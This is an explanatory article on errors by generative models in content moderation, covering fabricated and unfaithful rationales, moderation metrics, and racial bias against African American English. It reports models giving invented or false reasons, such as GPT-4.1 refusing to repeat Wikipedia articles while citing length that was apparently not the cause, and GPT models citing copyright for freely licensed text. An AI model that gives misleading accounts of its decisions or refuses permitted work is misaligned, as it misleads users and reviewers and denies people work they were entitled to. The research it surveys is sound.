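# How generative models misjudge speech in content moderation: fabricated reasons, inherited bias, and satire mistaken for hate or incitement

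## How a generative model judges a post, and how the judgment can be wrong

Content moderation means deciding whether a post breaks a platform's rules and what to do about it. For most of the history of social media, people did this with help from keyword filters and classifiers (programs that learn from labelled examples to tell forbidden posts from permitted ones). Since about 2023, platforms have also begun to use generative models, which produce text and are usually large language models of the kind behind ChatGPT. A platform can give the model its written rules and a post, then ask whether the post breaks them. Unlike older classifiers, the model can explain its answer in sentences, but the reason it gives can be false.

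Three kinds of error recur in the research. A model may give a reason that neither the post nor the rules support. It may flag harmless posts from some groups more often than from others. And it may mistake a joke, a quotation or a slogan for hatred or a call to violence.

### One post, from prompt to appeal

Suppose a platform bans attacks on people for their national origin but lets users quote such an attack to report or condemn it. A user writes: "Man on the bus told my mum to 'go back where you came from'. She was born two streets away." Under these rules, the post should stay up.

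The process starts when the model receives a post along with a policy prompt, which states the platform's rules in ordinary language. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), written for a model that the company released for this job, recommends that the prompt include instructions on how to answer, definitions of key terms, criteria that separate violating content from permitted content, and a few short examples close to the boundary. For the bus post, the criteria would have to include the exception for quotation, and one of the examples should probably be an insult that a user repeats to complain about it. OpenAI also advises against words like "generally" and "usually" and suggests a route to manual review for ambiguous cases.

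Pasting a platform's whole rulebook into the prompt may not work. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, counted 3,014 words in the policy of the social network Bluesky and 26,298 in Meta's. OpenAI says its own model works best with a policy of 400 to 600 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), though the model can handle about 10,000. A policy cut to 600 tokens loses exceptions, and only an exception protects the bus post. When Majumdar and colleagues added detailed enforcement rules to a prompt, the share of posts that their models flagged fell by roughly half. These findings come from different models, so a platform would have to test its own.

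In *Policy-as-Prompt*, Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025) review evidence that a prompt's layout can also alter a model's answers, for example when paragraphs become bullet points or the punctuation changes. They also point out that it is hard to verify that a prompt conveys what the policy's writers meant. The usual check, comparing the model's verdicts with people's, is indirect.

The model then returns its verdict, and a rationale if the prompt asks for one. OpenAI's guide describes three output formats, which are a bare 0 or 1, a digit with the number of the broken rule, and a fuller record that adds a confidence level and a sentence or two of justification. A good record for the bus post would give "no violation" with high confidence, on the grounds that the author repeats the remark to condemn it.

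The platform decides what to do with the model's judgment. It might remove only posts that the model flags with confidence above a high cut-off, called the threshold, send doubtful ones to a human reviewer and leave the rest alone. If the model flags the bus post by mistake, the post's author may get a notice and can appeal to have someone review the decision. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) describes systems in which language models also summarise evidence for reviewers and draft the explanations that users receive. A false rationale can therefore pass from the model's record into the notice, and from there to the person who hears the appeal.

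### The older way: a score without a reason

According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), a conventional classifier "never actually sees the safety policy". People label thousands of posts under the policy, and the classifier learns what the violating posts have in common, then gives each new post a score. If the policy changes, engineers have to retrain the classifier. Bluesky's automatic image labelling shows how blunt a score threshold can be. Majumdar and colleagues report that an image gets the label "self-harm" if a commercial classifier's score for that category reaches 0.96, but not if the score is 0.95.

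The best-known scoring tool is Perspective API, which Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017 as a free service. It takes a short text and returns a score between 0 and 1 for "toxicity", which Jigsaw defines as rudeness or disrespect likely to make people leave a discussion. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day, and publishers including the New York Times built it into their comment systems. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that used or studied the tool and lists many problems. The tool receives only the text, without information about the speaker, the target or the conversation. Jigsaw normalised its scores against a data set that was half toxic, so a score of 0.8 doesn't correspond to any frequency in a real comment section, and users mostly chose their thresholds ad hoc. Jigsaw also retrained the model without assigning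 version numbers. When researchers rescored one standard collection of texts with a later version, the number labelled toxic fell by 49%.

Perspective shuts down on December 31, 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* explains that AI capabilities have evolved and that demand for a standalone tool like Perspective has shrunk. Jigsaw offers users no help migrating, but mentions that other tools inspired by Perspective exist.

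### Which models give reasons

| Kind | Examples | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring endpoint | Perspective API, OpenAI's Moderation API | The text | Scores by category, no rationale |
| Guard model | Llama Guard, ShieldGemma, WildGuard | The text, usually checked against a built-in list of harms | A label, usually without a rationale |
| General-purpose model | GPT, Gemini, Gemma | A policy prompt and the text | A verdict, with a rationale on request |

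A guard model is a language model that its developer has trained further to label text as safe or unsafe. Developers built most guard models to screen chatbot users' questions and chatbots' replies, not to moderate social networks. A platform that uses one unchanged also adopts its developer's idea of harm. When Majumdar and colleagues replaced Llama Guard's own policy with Bluesky's, the model did better, but still worse than the general-purpose model from which Meta had made it.

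The categories are beginning to overlap. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-safeguard for classification, like a guard model, but it accepts any written policy and writes out its reasoning. *CoPE* (2025) presents a small model for the same purpose and treats following the policy's plain meaning as essential. *RealGuard* (2026) describes a guard model that gives rationales, and its evaluation rates them separately from the labels. This is sensible because the explanation in one of its published examples supports a wrong label.

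### Counting the errors

Take 100 posts that people have already labelled, and suppose a model produces these verdicts:

| | Model flags | Model permits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks the rules | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Permitted by the rules | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

The nine permitted posts that the model flagged are false positives. The bus post would be one if the model flagged it. The two rule-breaking posts that the model let through are false negatives. The standard measures are all calculated from these cells.

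| Measure | Meaning | Here |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Share of all posts that break the rules | 10/100 = 10% |
| Precision | Share of flagged posts that really break the rules | 8/17 = 47% |
| Recall | Share of rule-breaking posts that the model flags | 8/10 = 80% |
| False positive rate | Share of permitted posts that the model flags | 9/90 = 10% |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR/(P + R) | 0.59 |
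| Cohen's kappa | Agreement with the human labels beyond chance | 0.53 |

Kappa measures agreement beyond chance. The model and the human labels agree on 89 posts out of 100. Two judges who flagged 17% and 10% of posts at random would agree 76.4% of the time (0.17 × 0.10 + 0.83 × 0.90). Kappa divides the agreement above that level by the most it could be, which gives (0.89 − 0.764)/(1 − 0.764) = 0.53. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level.

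Accuracy alone can be badly misleading here. A model that permitted every post would judge 90 correctly, one more than the model in the table, but its recall and kappa would both be zero.

Precision also depends heavily on how common unsafe posts are. Human labellers in the study by Majumdar and colleagues judged only 2.7% of 1,000 randomly drawn Bluesky posts unsafe. If the model in the table judged 1,000 posts like those with the same recall and false positive rate, it would catch about 22 of the 27 unsafe posts and wrongly flag about 97 of the 973 safe ones. Its precision would drop from 47% to 18%. A test set with a higher share of unsafe posts than an ordinary feed therefore overstates how precise a model would be on that feed.

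Models also differ in whether they flag too much or too little. Kath and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2-Chat labelled too many texts abusive, while Flan-T5 and OPT-IML labelled too few. These models are old, and newer ones may err differently, but a platform that swaps one model for another could change its balance of errors without changing its policy.

All of this assumes that the human labels are right. On Bluesky's posts, two of the researchers agreed with a kappa of 0.81, which is high. When they chose the better decision on posts where two models had disagreed, their kappa fell to 0.27. For contested posts, the "correct" row of the table therefore depends partly on who labelled them.

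The gap between two groups is the difference between their false positive rates. Suppose 60 of the 90 permitted posts come from one group of users and 30 from another, and the model flags three posts from the larger group and six from the smaller. The rates are 5% and 20%, so the gap is 15 percentage points, and the overall rate of 10% matches neither group's rate. Real comparisons need far larger samples, because with only 30 posts, one extra flag moves the smaller group's rate by more than three points.

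### A wrong reason, an unequal rate, a misread intention

None of these measures evaluates the rationale. Suppose the model correctly permits the bus post and explains, "The author is a journalist quoting a court record, which the news exemption allows." The post mentions no journalist or court record, and the policy has no news exemption, but the verdict still counts among the 81 correct ones. This rationale is a fabricated reason, meaning that it asserts something found in neither the post nor the policy. A team that looked only at precision and recall would never find it.

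OpenAI's user guide for gpt-oss-safeguard claims that the model reasons more carefully when the prompt demands a rationale. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), published the same day, warns that the model's written reasoning can contain hallucinated content, including language that does not reflect the policy it was supposed to apply. Both could be true, because writing out reasons might improve the model's verdicts on average even if some of the reasons are invented.

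A rationale can describe the post accurately and still have had nothing to do with the verdict. If the model let the bus post through only because it contained no swear words, then "the author condemns the remark" is true of the post but doesn't explain the decision. Such a rationale is called unfaithful. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), a study of how models explain denied requests, cites earlier evidence that tuning such explanations for plausibility makes them somewhat less faithful. It also raises a problem that would apply to appeals. When a request fails for two independent reasons and the explanation names only one, the reader can fix that one and fail again.

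A reviewer cannot detect an unequal error rate from a single verdict. Each of the six flags on the smaller group's posts might look defensible on its own. The pattern appears only when someone compares what share of each group's permitted posts the model flagged.

A model can identify the words in a post correctly but misread what the author is doing with them. In the bus post, it finds "go back where you came from" and attributes the sentiment to the person complaining about it. Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026) tried to isolate this error in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*. They gave four language models the same texts under separate criteria for offensive wording, the author's harmful intention, and usable instructions for doing harm. Under the wording criterion, the models often flagged mild, joking or quoted language that the criterion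 told them to allow. Under the intention criterion, they missed implied hostility. On one large set of online comments, Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the intention labels 92% of the time but caught only a quarter of the comments with harmful intent. This is another case of the accuracy trap, because agreement was high only because most of the comments had no harmful intent.

Zhang and colleagues derived those labels from scores that another model, GPT-4.1, assigned, and on a separate data set the resulting intention labels matched the original annotations only 75% of the time. So the direction of the errors is probably more reliable than the exact figures.

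One bad flag can combine all of these errors. A model might misread the bus post, cite an invented threat as the reason for flagging it, and do both more often when the writer is an immigrant. Correcting the invented threat in the notice would not restore the post, and restoring the post would barely change the gap between groups.

### What supporters hoped for, and what ECNL warned of

Supporters expected language models to handle context better than the systems they replaced. Dave Willner, who helped write Facebook's first content rules and later worked on safety policy at OpenAI, made this case at Harvard in March 2024. Just Security's *Is Generative AI the Answer for the Failures of Content Moderation?* reports his view that existing moderation "doesn't work very well" because outsourced reviewers are badly paid and traumatised, and both they and the automated systems miss nuance and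 irony. Supporters argued that a language model would apply the rules more consistently and adapt within hours when the rules changed. It could also tell users why a post had been removed, which most platforms did badly or not at all. OpenAI's claims about accuracy were more modest. In its August 2023 comparison, GPT-4 performed as well as lightly trained human moderators but worse than experienced ones.

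In April 2025, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), a civil liberties organisation, published the most extensive early criticism, Wisniak's *Algorithmic Gatekeepers* (2025). Wisniak warned that language models misinterpret irony, satire and reclaimed slurs, state falsehoods confidently, and over-enforce and under-enforce the rules in ways that harm marginalised groups most. She also warned that because many platforms build on the same few models, one developer's mistake about, for example, pro-Palestinian speech can spread to every service that fails to correct it. Meta, which moved in 2026 to replace human reviewers with language models, both develops models and runs platforms.

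The report catalogues risks better than it measures them. Wisniak said in an interview with Hendrix (2025), *Considering the Human Rights Impacts of LLM Content Moderation*, that much of the work was imagining possible harms and then asking engineers and others whether they made sense. She also drew on computer science papers, and one result she cites fits the table above. A moderation system based on a language model correctly left alone 92.3% of permitted posts and caught 43.1% of rule-breaking ones. Its false positive rate was therefore 7.7% and its recall 43.1%, so this system erred mostly by letting rule-breaking posts through.

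Wisniak's scepticism about the supporters' numbers seems fair. Google researchers had reported 90% agreement with human verdicts on 50,000 comments, but she knew of no independent study that confirmed such claims. An agreement rate also means little unless we know what share of the comments broke the rules.

Wisniak opposed letting the models decide by themselves what speech is permissible, but she did not want platforms to abandon them. She preferred that they sort simple cases, give human moderators a second opinion and explain decisions to users. She and the supporters come closest to agreeing on explanation, which is also the use most directly undermined if the model makes up its reasons.

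## Fabricated reasons: what happened when people read a model's explanations

A platform that shows a model's explanations to reviewers or users relies on those people to notice when an explanation is wrong. Wang, Hee and colleagues ran an early test of this with GPT-3, a model now several generations old. In *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation* (2023), they asked 2,400 people in the United States to judge tweets, most of them shown with a GPT-3 explanation. The explanations moved people's judgments sometimes toward the right answer and sometimes toward the wrong one.

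### The GPT-3 survey

Wang and colleagues drew 100 tweets from HateXplain, a data set in which three people had labelled each post: 25 that all three had called hateful, 25 that all three had called normal, and 50 on which they had split two to one. The researchers prompted GPT-3 to explain why each tweet was hateful and, separately, why it was non-hateful. They then repeated both prompts with "Let's think step-by-step" added, which produces longer reasoning. A final prompt requested only the tweet's context and didn't mention hate. GPT-3 therefore had to argue for both labels on every tweet, even when all three labellers had rejected one of them.

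Each participant saw one tweet and rated its hatefulness from 1 to 5. Some saw the tweet alone, and others saw it with one explanation or with two opposing ones. These were the average ratings:

| Explanation shown | Tweets labelled non-hateful | Tweets labelled hateful |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.16 | 3.96 |
| Why it is hateful | 3.64 | 3.94 |
| Why it is not hateful | 2.73 | 3.57 |
| Both | 3.14 | 3.97 |
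| Step by step, hateful | 3.25 | 4.39 |
| Step by step, not hateful | 2.69 | 3.81 |
| Step by step, both | 3.13 | 4.11 |
| Context only | 2.82 | 4.05 |

When readers saw a short argument that a harmless tweet was hateful, their average hatefulness rating rose by about half a point. The opposite argument lowered it by almost as much, and seeing both hardly changed it.

Participants also rated the explanations. For the non-hateful tweets, short explanations defending the wrong answer scored higher than those defending the right one on fluency, informativeness, soundness and persuasiveness (3.37 against 3.03 for persuasiveness). Wang and colleagues point out that many of these tweets contain slurs that are not hateful in context, which made it harder for GPT-3 to write a reasonable explanation of why the tweets were not hateful. Human reviewers would also most need help with such posts.

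One tweet told its reader to "maybe ban the nazis" before worrying about the author's own tweets. It was labeled non-hateful, and two of the three people who saw it without an explanation agreed. When asked why the tweet was hateful, GPT-3 wrote that it played down the severity of Nazi ideology and accused concerned people of overreacting, though the tweet does neither. Two of the three people who read that explanation rated the tweet hateful.

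The study's best-known result is that the explanations led people to misclassify roughly 20% of the tweets. Wang and colleagues counted a tweet as misclassified when the majority view of three people who had read an explanation differed from that of three others who had not, so some of the changes may have been corrections. Panels of three also disagree by chance. If 70% of the public would call a tweet hateful, two panels that saw no explanation would reach different majorities about 34% of the time. The half-point shifts in the averages are firmer evidence, because each average draws on about 150 ratings and the shifts were statistically significant.

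The fewest verdicts changed when people were shown both sides step by step. But these paired explanations averaged 173 words, and 69 of the 300 people who received them never scrolled to the end. When Wang and colleagues excluded them, even fewer verdicts changed. Reviewers with long queues would probably be tempted to skip the second half too.

### Later experiments with readers

In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) studied people who report posts. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires users who report illegal content to give reasons, and most users don't know the law well enough to do this. The researchers showed 450 people in Germany a mock feed with ten harmless posts and two illegal ones. A third worked without help, a third saw one suggested provision of German law with a short rationale, and the rest saw arguments for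 and against several provisions. The researchers deliberately made the help right for one illegal post and wrong for the other.

| Share who chose the correct provision | One suggestion with a rationale | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Help was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Help was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |

The arguments for and against misled people much less, even though the researchers had slanted them towards the wrong provision too. They took longer to read, and the median decision with correct help took 236 seconds instead of 204. Plausible errors misled people most, such as suggesting the law on incitement for a post that broke the law on hate speech. People spotted the error far more easily when the suggested provision was irrelevant.

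Both posts were illegal, which limits what the experiment shows about moderation. It measured whether people cited the wrong rule, not whether a bad rationale could make them report a harmless post. The balanced arguments did not make people more lenient. When the wrong suggestion was a law that was too broad, more than 80% of participants in both groups that received help chose a severe penalty. Neither kind of help reliably improved or worsened the reasons that participants wrote themselves.

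In *Explain the Flag*, Liartis, Kaldeli and colleagues (2026) give some evidence that a model's explanation can be well written even when its content is poor. They asked 18 people from organisations that work on hate speech, digital rights and online safety to rate explanations written by Claude Sonnet 3.7 and by smaller models of the Llama family. Claude's explanations in English scored 4.24 out of 5 for content and 4.66 for fluency. In Greek, where Claude wrongly flagged more texts, the content score fell to 3.35 while fluency stayed above 4. Explanations of wrong verdicts tended to add irrelevant detail, and some exaggerated how toxic a text was. Liartis and colleagues think that part of this padding compensated for uncertainty and was not outright hallucination, but a reader would have trouble telling the difference.

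*Safeguarding Decentralized Social Media* (La Cava and Tagarelli, 2024) reports a more favourable result from Mastodon, a social network made up of independently run servers. Thirty experts, including server administrators, compared the output of six small models on 30 posts and typically rated the justifications above 4 out of 5. However, each expert first picked the best of the six outputs and then rated only that one. They were also asked how well the justification fitted the model's score, so a fabricated reason could still get a high rating.

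The best evidence that explanations help comes from outside moderation. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment with questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. People who saw a model's answer with its explanation got 72.5% of the questions right, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only the answer. They also recovered from the model's mistakes more often than people with any other kind of help, though only 47.5% of the time. Explanations may have helped more here than in moderation because an LSAT question contains everything a reader needs to check the argument, while a post often does not.

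The LSAT experiment also separated the effect of a model's verdict from the effect of its reasons, which the moderation studies did not. An explanation that begins "This tweet is hateful because" gives a verdict as well as a reason, and the verdict alone might sway the reader. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Sekwenz and colleagues had a group that saw only a verdict. *The explanation makes sense* (2026), a study of people classifying news, found that readers came to rely more on AI explanations, but it also showed the label and the explanation together. So there is good evidence that people follow a model's bad advice when it comes with a rationale, but much weaker evidence that the rationale itself persuades them.

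### Where a fabricated reason comes from

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next token, given everything before it. A prompt that asks why a tweet is hateful already assumes that it is, and the most likely reply is a reason, because people usually answer such questions with one. Wang and colleagues also put four sample answers in each prompt, chosen partly because they were persuasive. A model could still reply that the tweet isn't hateful, but nothing in this set-up encouraged that reply.

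Platforms wouldn't normally tell the model what to decide, but it can still end up justifying a verdict that is already set if its answer gives the verdict first. In *Watch Your Language* (2023), Kumar, AbuHashem and Durumeric asked GPT-3.5 to act as moderator for 95 Reddit communities. Their prompt asked for a yes or no, then the broken rules, then a severity rating and finally an explanation. The model therefore wrote its explanation as a continuation of text that already contained its verdict. The Mastodon prompt also asked for the score before the justification.

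Reasoning that comes before the verdict can influence it, but can still be wrong. When GPT-3 reasoned step by step about why the "ban the nazis" tweet was hateful, it first said, correctly, that the author wanted Nazis banned. It still reached the conclusion the prompt had asked for, saying that the tweet played down the seriousness of Nazis.

Missing information is another cause. A model that sees a reply without the comment it answers has to guess what the exchange was about. When Kumar and colleagues added the earlier comment to the prompt, GPT-3.5 corrected 35% of its wrong verdicts. Vague rules cause a similar problem. La Cava and Tagarelli warn that if a server's only rule is "be good", a model may hallucinate reasons or apply general ideas of good behaviour that the server's members never adopted. Liartis and colleagues tried to supply the missing information by giving the model a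 dictionary entry for each suspect word and telling it to reuse the wording. That ties the explanation to a source, but an explanation that repeats the prompt's wording can still misdescribe the post.

### Content, rules and motives that were not there

Some fabricated reasons misstate what a post contains. In its short defence of the "ban the nazis" tweet, GPT-3 reached the right verdict but wrote that the tweet's author wanted the government to do the banning, though the tweet doesn't mention a government. Readers rated this explanation 4 out of 5 for persuasiveness. When asked for context, GPT-3 linked the same tweet to a recent controversy over Twitter's bans. It had been given only the tweet and the sample answers in the prompt, so this was a guess stated as fact. Readers rated it 4 out of 5 for informativeness.

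A rationale can also deny something that is in the post. *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a sentence that calls the idea of science as a male endeavour "scientifically sound". One reason listed for judging the sentence non-toxic is that it makes no generalisations about people based on gender.

Models also misapply real rules. Kumar and colleagues studied GPT-3.5's mistakes on r/worldnews, a large Reddit community for international news. One comment mocked another user for blaming everything on a "Jew Boogeyman". The commenter was defending Jewish people against a stereotype, but the model flagged the comment under the rule against hate speech. However, the researchers agreed with the model over Reddit's human moderators in 48% of the cases counted as its false positives, so a stated reason can be right even when it contradicts the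 official label.

People can also miss a misapplied rule. La Cava and Tagarelli present as a success a model's judgment of a post that swore at "older folks" for calling young people lazy. The model cited two of the server's rules, one against being obnoxious, which the post clearly broke, and one against bigotry and hate speech. It is at least doubtful that an angry reply to a complaint about young people counts as hate speech, and a user who received that notice could reasonably object to the second citation.

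Models also make up motives and victims. In a separate test, GPT-4 flagged a sports comment that called a coach foolish, on the grounds that the coach would find it hurtful, though the coach wasn't part of the conversation. Kumar and colleagues write that GPT-4 mistook the person under discussion for a target of harassment in 47% of the false positives they examined, but their table of error types has no such category. The claim that the "ban the nazis" author was excusing Nazis is an invented motive. Errors like these are harder to check than a misquotation because a reviewer first has to work out what the author meant.

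### Refusing to repeat Wikipedia

An unfaithful rationale is even harder to catch because what it says can be true. To expose one, someone has to change the supposed cause and see whether the decision changes. The clearest example comes from a study of chatbots refusing to produce text, rather than moderating users' posts.

In the summer of 2025, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, repeatedly asked GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and the Chinese model DeepSeek to repeat the text of 3,121 Wikipedia articles. The models rarely refused, with rates between 1.2% and 3.9%. Of GPT-4.1's refusals, 69.8% cited length. In August, for example, it refused to repeat the article on the persecution of Uyghurs in China. The refusal described the article as very long, detailed and sensitive, and said that repeating the whole text was not practical. The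 article was among the longest 3%, but GPT-4.1 had repeated longer ones more than 380 times.

The researchers then took the articles that had been refused for their length, shortened them to 19,000 characters, about the median in their collection, and tried again. GPT-4.1 repeated some of them but refused others again, still citing length. Length was probably not the real reason for those repeated refusals. It may have contributed to others, and chance played some part, since the same model sometimes repeated an article in one round and refused it in another.

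GPT-5 more often gave policy or legal reasons. One was that an article on the "Weinstein effect", the wave of sexual misconduct allegations against prominent men, might be defamatory. It also declined to repeat an article on "tech bros" on the grounds that it could not verify recent claims about real people, but it repeated many other articles about public figures and recent events. Some of the GPT models' refusals cited copyright, although Wikipedia's licence lets anyone reproduce its text with attribution. DeepSeek seldom gave reasons and often returned only an error message that the content posed a risk. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the law on what chatbots write is unsettled, but they doubt that Wikipedia articles expose the companies to much liability. They also don't assume that any of these explanations describes how the model reached its decision.

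### Testing whether a reason is the real one

Researchers distinguish a faithful explanation from one that is merely plausible, meaning that people find it believable. Rehman, Kasu and colleagues (2026), in *X-MuTeST*, use two standard measures of faithfulness for explanations that pick out words in a post. Both start from the probability that the model assigns to its verdict:

- Comprehensiveness is the fall in that probability when the chosen words are removed. A large fall means that the words mattered.
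- Sufficiency is the fall when only the chosen words remain. A small fall means that they nearly support the verdict by themselves.

Suppose a classifier gives the bus post a 90% probability of being permitted, and its explanation cites the words "told my mum to", which show that the author is reporting the remark. If the probability drops to 40% without those words, comprehensiveness is 0.5. If the probability is 85% with those words alone, sufficiency is 0.05. Both results would suggest that the explanation is faithful.

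Rehman and colleagues could not calculate either score for GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 or a Mistral model, because the models did not return probabilities with their prompted answers. The researchers could only compare the words these models picked with the words people had picked, which measures plausibility. A model could do well on plausibility by naming the words a person would find offensive, whatever had produced its verdict. Both scores apply to highlighted words, so they don't directly test a sentence such as "the author condemns the remark".

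Another approach is to build the explanation from a record of the decision. In *MoMoE* (2025), a system for Reddit communities, several specialised models judge a comment. The system records its decision and confidence, and GPT-4o turns the record into a short note for moderators. From the note, they might learn that the "Civility and Respect" model had the most weight and that the models largely disagreed. The developers checked 120 notes by hand and found that all of them reflected the record, although with a sample of this size the true error rate could still be around 2.5%. The record also includes phrases that a language model picked out as possibly problematic, but these are guesses about what affected the decision. Users would not learn much about what was wrong with a comment from knowing which specialised model had the most weight.

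None of these studies measured how often fabricated reasons occur in live moderation, and their percentages can't be used to estimate that rate. Wang and colleagues made GPT-3 defend wrong answers, and Sekwenz and colleagues planted the errors themselves. Kumar and colleagues looked closely only at wrong verdicts, which leaves out false reasons given for correct ones. To estimate the rate, researchers would need a random sample of a platform's decisions, each with the post, the rules in force at the time and the exact rationale.

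### Whether a bad reason is better than none

Liartis and colleagues argue that users can't understand or contest a decision without an explanation. On this view, even a wrong reason is useful. If the person who wrote the bus post receives a notice that says only "hate speech", they have to guess what went wrong, but if it says they threatened a passenger, they can answer that the post contains no threat.

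This argument works well for some fabricated reasons. Anyone can disprove an invented threat by reading the post, or an invented rule by checking the platform's rules, if they are published. The argument is weaker for invented motives, since the author may have only their own word as evidence. It mostly fails for unfaithful rationales, because a user can fix the stated problem and still get the same verdict, as happened with some of the shortened Wikipedia articles.

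The person reviewing an appeal may also be drawn towards the model's verdict if they read its rationale before the post, as many of the readers in these experiments were. A platform could give the user the rationale but withhold it from the reviewer until they have judged the post. It could also show the reviewer the best case on each side, which worked better than a single suggestion for Sekwenz and colleagues' participants. There is little evidence for using either arrangement in appeals, and both would take up some of the time that platforms hope to save by having a model write the explanation.

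## Dialect: how African American English came to be scored as offensive

Much of the research on unequal error rates concerns African American English, a rule-governed variety of English spoken mainly by Black Americans. Its grammar draws distinctions that standard English lacks. For example, "he be working late" means he usually works late, while "he working late" means he is working late now.

Toxicity scores can be badly wrong for African American English. In an example from *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019), Perspective API scored "I saw him yesterday" at 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" at 95%, although speakers of the dialect understand the second sentence as a harmless way of saying the first.

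Sap and colleagues trace the problem to training data labelled by people who don't know the dialect. On their account, these labellers mark harmless tweets as offensive, the classifier learns to associate the dialect's words with that label, and it then flags new posts that contain them. The classifiers they tested predate today's language models, so their numbers don't measure how those models behave, but similar classifiers are still around. *How AI Fails* (2025) reports that toxic-bert, a freely available classifier, scored African American English as 1.8 times as toxic as standard English.

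### From labels to flags

Sap and colleagues studied two collections of tweets labelled by crowdworkers. The smaller had about 25,000 tweets, labelled "hate speech", "offensive" or "none". The larger had about 100,000, labelled "hateful", "abusive", "spam" or "none". Twitter profiles don't usually include the author's race, so the researchers estimated each tweet's dialect from its words, using a statistical model built from 60 million geotagged tweets and census data.

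The more a tweet looked like African American English, the more likely it was to be labelled "offensive" (a correlation of 0.42, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one) or "abusive" (0.35). The correlation with "hate speech" in the smaller collection was slightly below zero, so its labellers tended to find the dialect rude rather than hateful.

The researchers trained a classifier on each collection and counted how often it gave a tweet a label that the human labellers had not.

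| Label wrongly given | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| "Offensive" (smaller collection) | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| "Abusive" (larger collection) | 26.0% | 4.5% |

The 46.3% may include some tweets that labellers marked as hate speech and the classifier labelled only offensive, so it isn't an error rate for harmless tweets alone. But the table treats the human labels as correct. If a labeller wrongly marked a harmless tweet as offensive and the classifier gave it the same label, that counts as a success, so the true gap could be larger.

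The classifier trained on the smaller collection was more accurate on African American English (94.3%) than on white-aligned English (87.5%). This is probably because labellers had called most tweets in the dialect offensive, and a classifier that flags nearly everything will usually match labels like that. A developer who compared only accuracy would have concluded that the system worked better for Black users.

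Sap and colleagues also ran the same classifier on tweets from people who had reported their own race in a survey, so they didn't have to infer race from dialect. On average, it gave tweets by African Americans a 20.0% probability of being offensive, compared with 13.5% for tweets by white users. A smaller gap makes sense here, since many African Americans write in the dialect only some of the time or not at all. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on five sets of tweets and found a bias against African American English in all of them.

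### Did the labellers misread the dialect?

To find out whether the labellers' ignorance was to blame, Sap and colleagues had new crowdworkers judge 1,351 tweets. One group saw only the tweet. Another also saw its estimated dialect, and a third saw the author's likely race. These are the shares of "yes" answers for tweets in African American English:

| Question | Tweet only | Told the dialect | Told the likely race |
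|---|---|---|---|
| Could it offend anyone? | 42.5% | 33.1% | 30.1% |
| Does it offend you? | 26.9% | 23.2% | 18.0% |

All of these drops were statistically significant except the one from 26.9% to 23.2%. Background information changed people's judgments, which supports the idea that labels depend on what the labeller knows.

It is less clear whether knowing the dialect changed the workers' answers. The instructions for both informed groups also mentioned that certain words are harmless in African American English, so some workers may have just followed the hint. Others may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced, as Sap and colleagues acknowledge. No one established which tweets were actually offensive, so some of the new answers could have been too lenient.

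Prejudice is another possible cause. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review of this research, reports that *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) found that labellers who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. Telling these labellers the author's race might not help. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022), an earlier survey, warns that this kind of prompting can strengthen labellers' biases instead of suppressing them.

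Better labels might not be enough. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) points out that a classifier can exaggerate a link between dialect and abuse even when every label is right. If its training data contains many abusive tweets in African American English and few harmless ones, the classifier can learn to treat the dialect itself as a sign of abuse. The paper proposes training the classifier to rely less on signs of dialect.

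### The objection about topics and swearing

The correlations could also arise because people who tweet in African American English write about different subjects or swear more, and the classifiers react to that rather than to the dialect. Sap and colleagues assumed that the average tweet is no more toxic in one dialect than in another, but admitted that checking this would require a deep understanding of social norms around swearing.

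The way researchers gathered the tweets strengthens the objection. They started the smaller collection by searching for terms from an online database of hate speech, so its sample of African American English was probably unusual. Perspective's toxicity scores correlated with the dialect at 0.31 and 0.45 in the two labelled collections, but at only 0.06 in a random sample of 100,000 tweets from a more general collection.

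To test whether any single word explained their results, Sap and colleagues took one word at a time and left out every tweet that contained it. Almost all the correlations held up. The exception was the correlation between the dialect and the "hateful" label in the larger collection, which fell from 0.14 to 0.05 when they left out tweets containing a reclaimed slur. Davidson and colleagues compared tweets that shared a keyword and found that the gap usually shrank but didn't disappear. Resende (2024), in *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*, controlled for grammar, types of word and meaning, and still found bias in most of the six tools tested.

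These checks make it unlikely that swearing or topic fully explain the difference in scores, but statistical controls can only adjust for variables that were measured. Writing the same message in both dialects is a cleaner solution because it keeps the topic the same.

### Matched texts, and what pretraining adds

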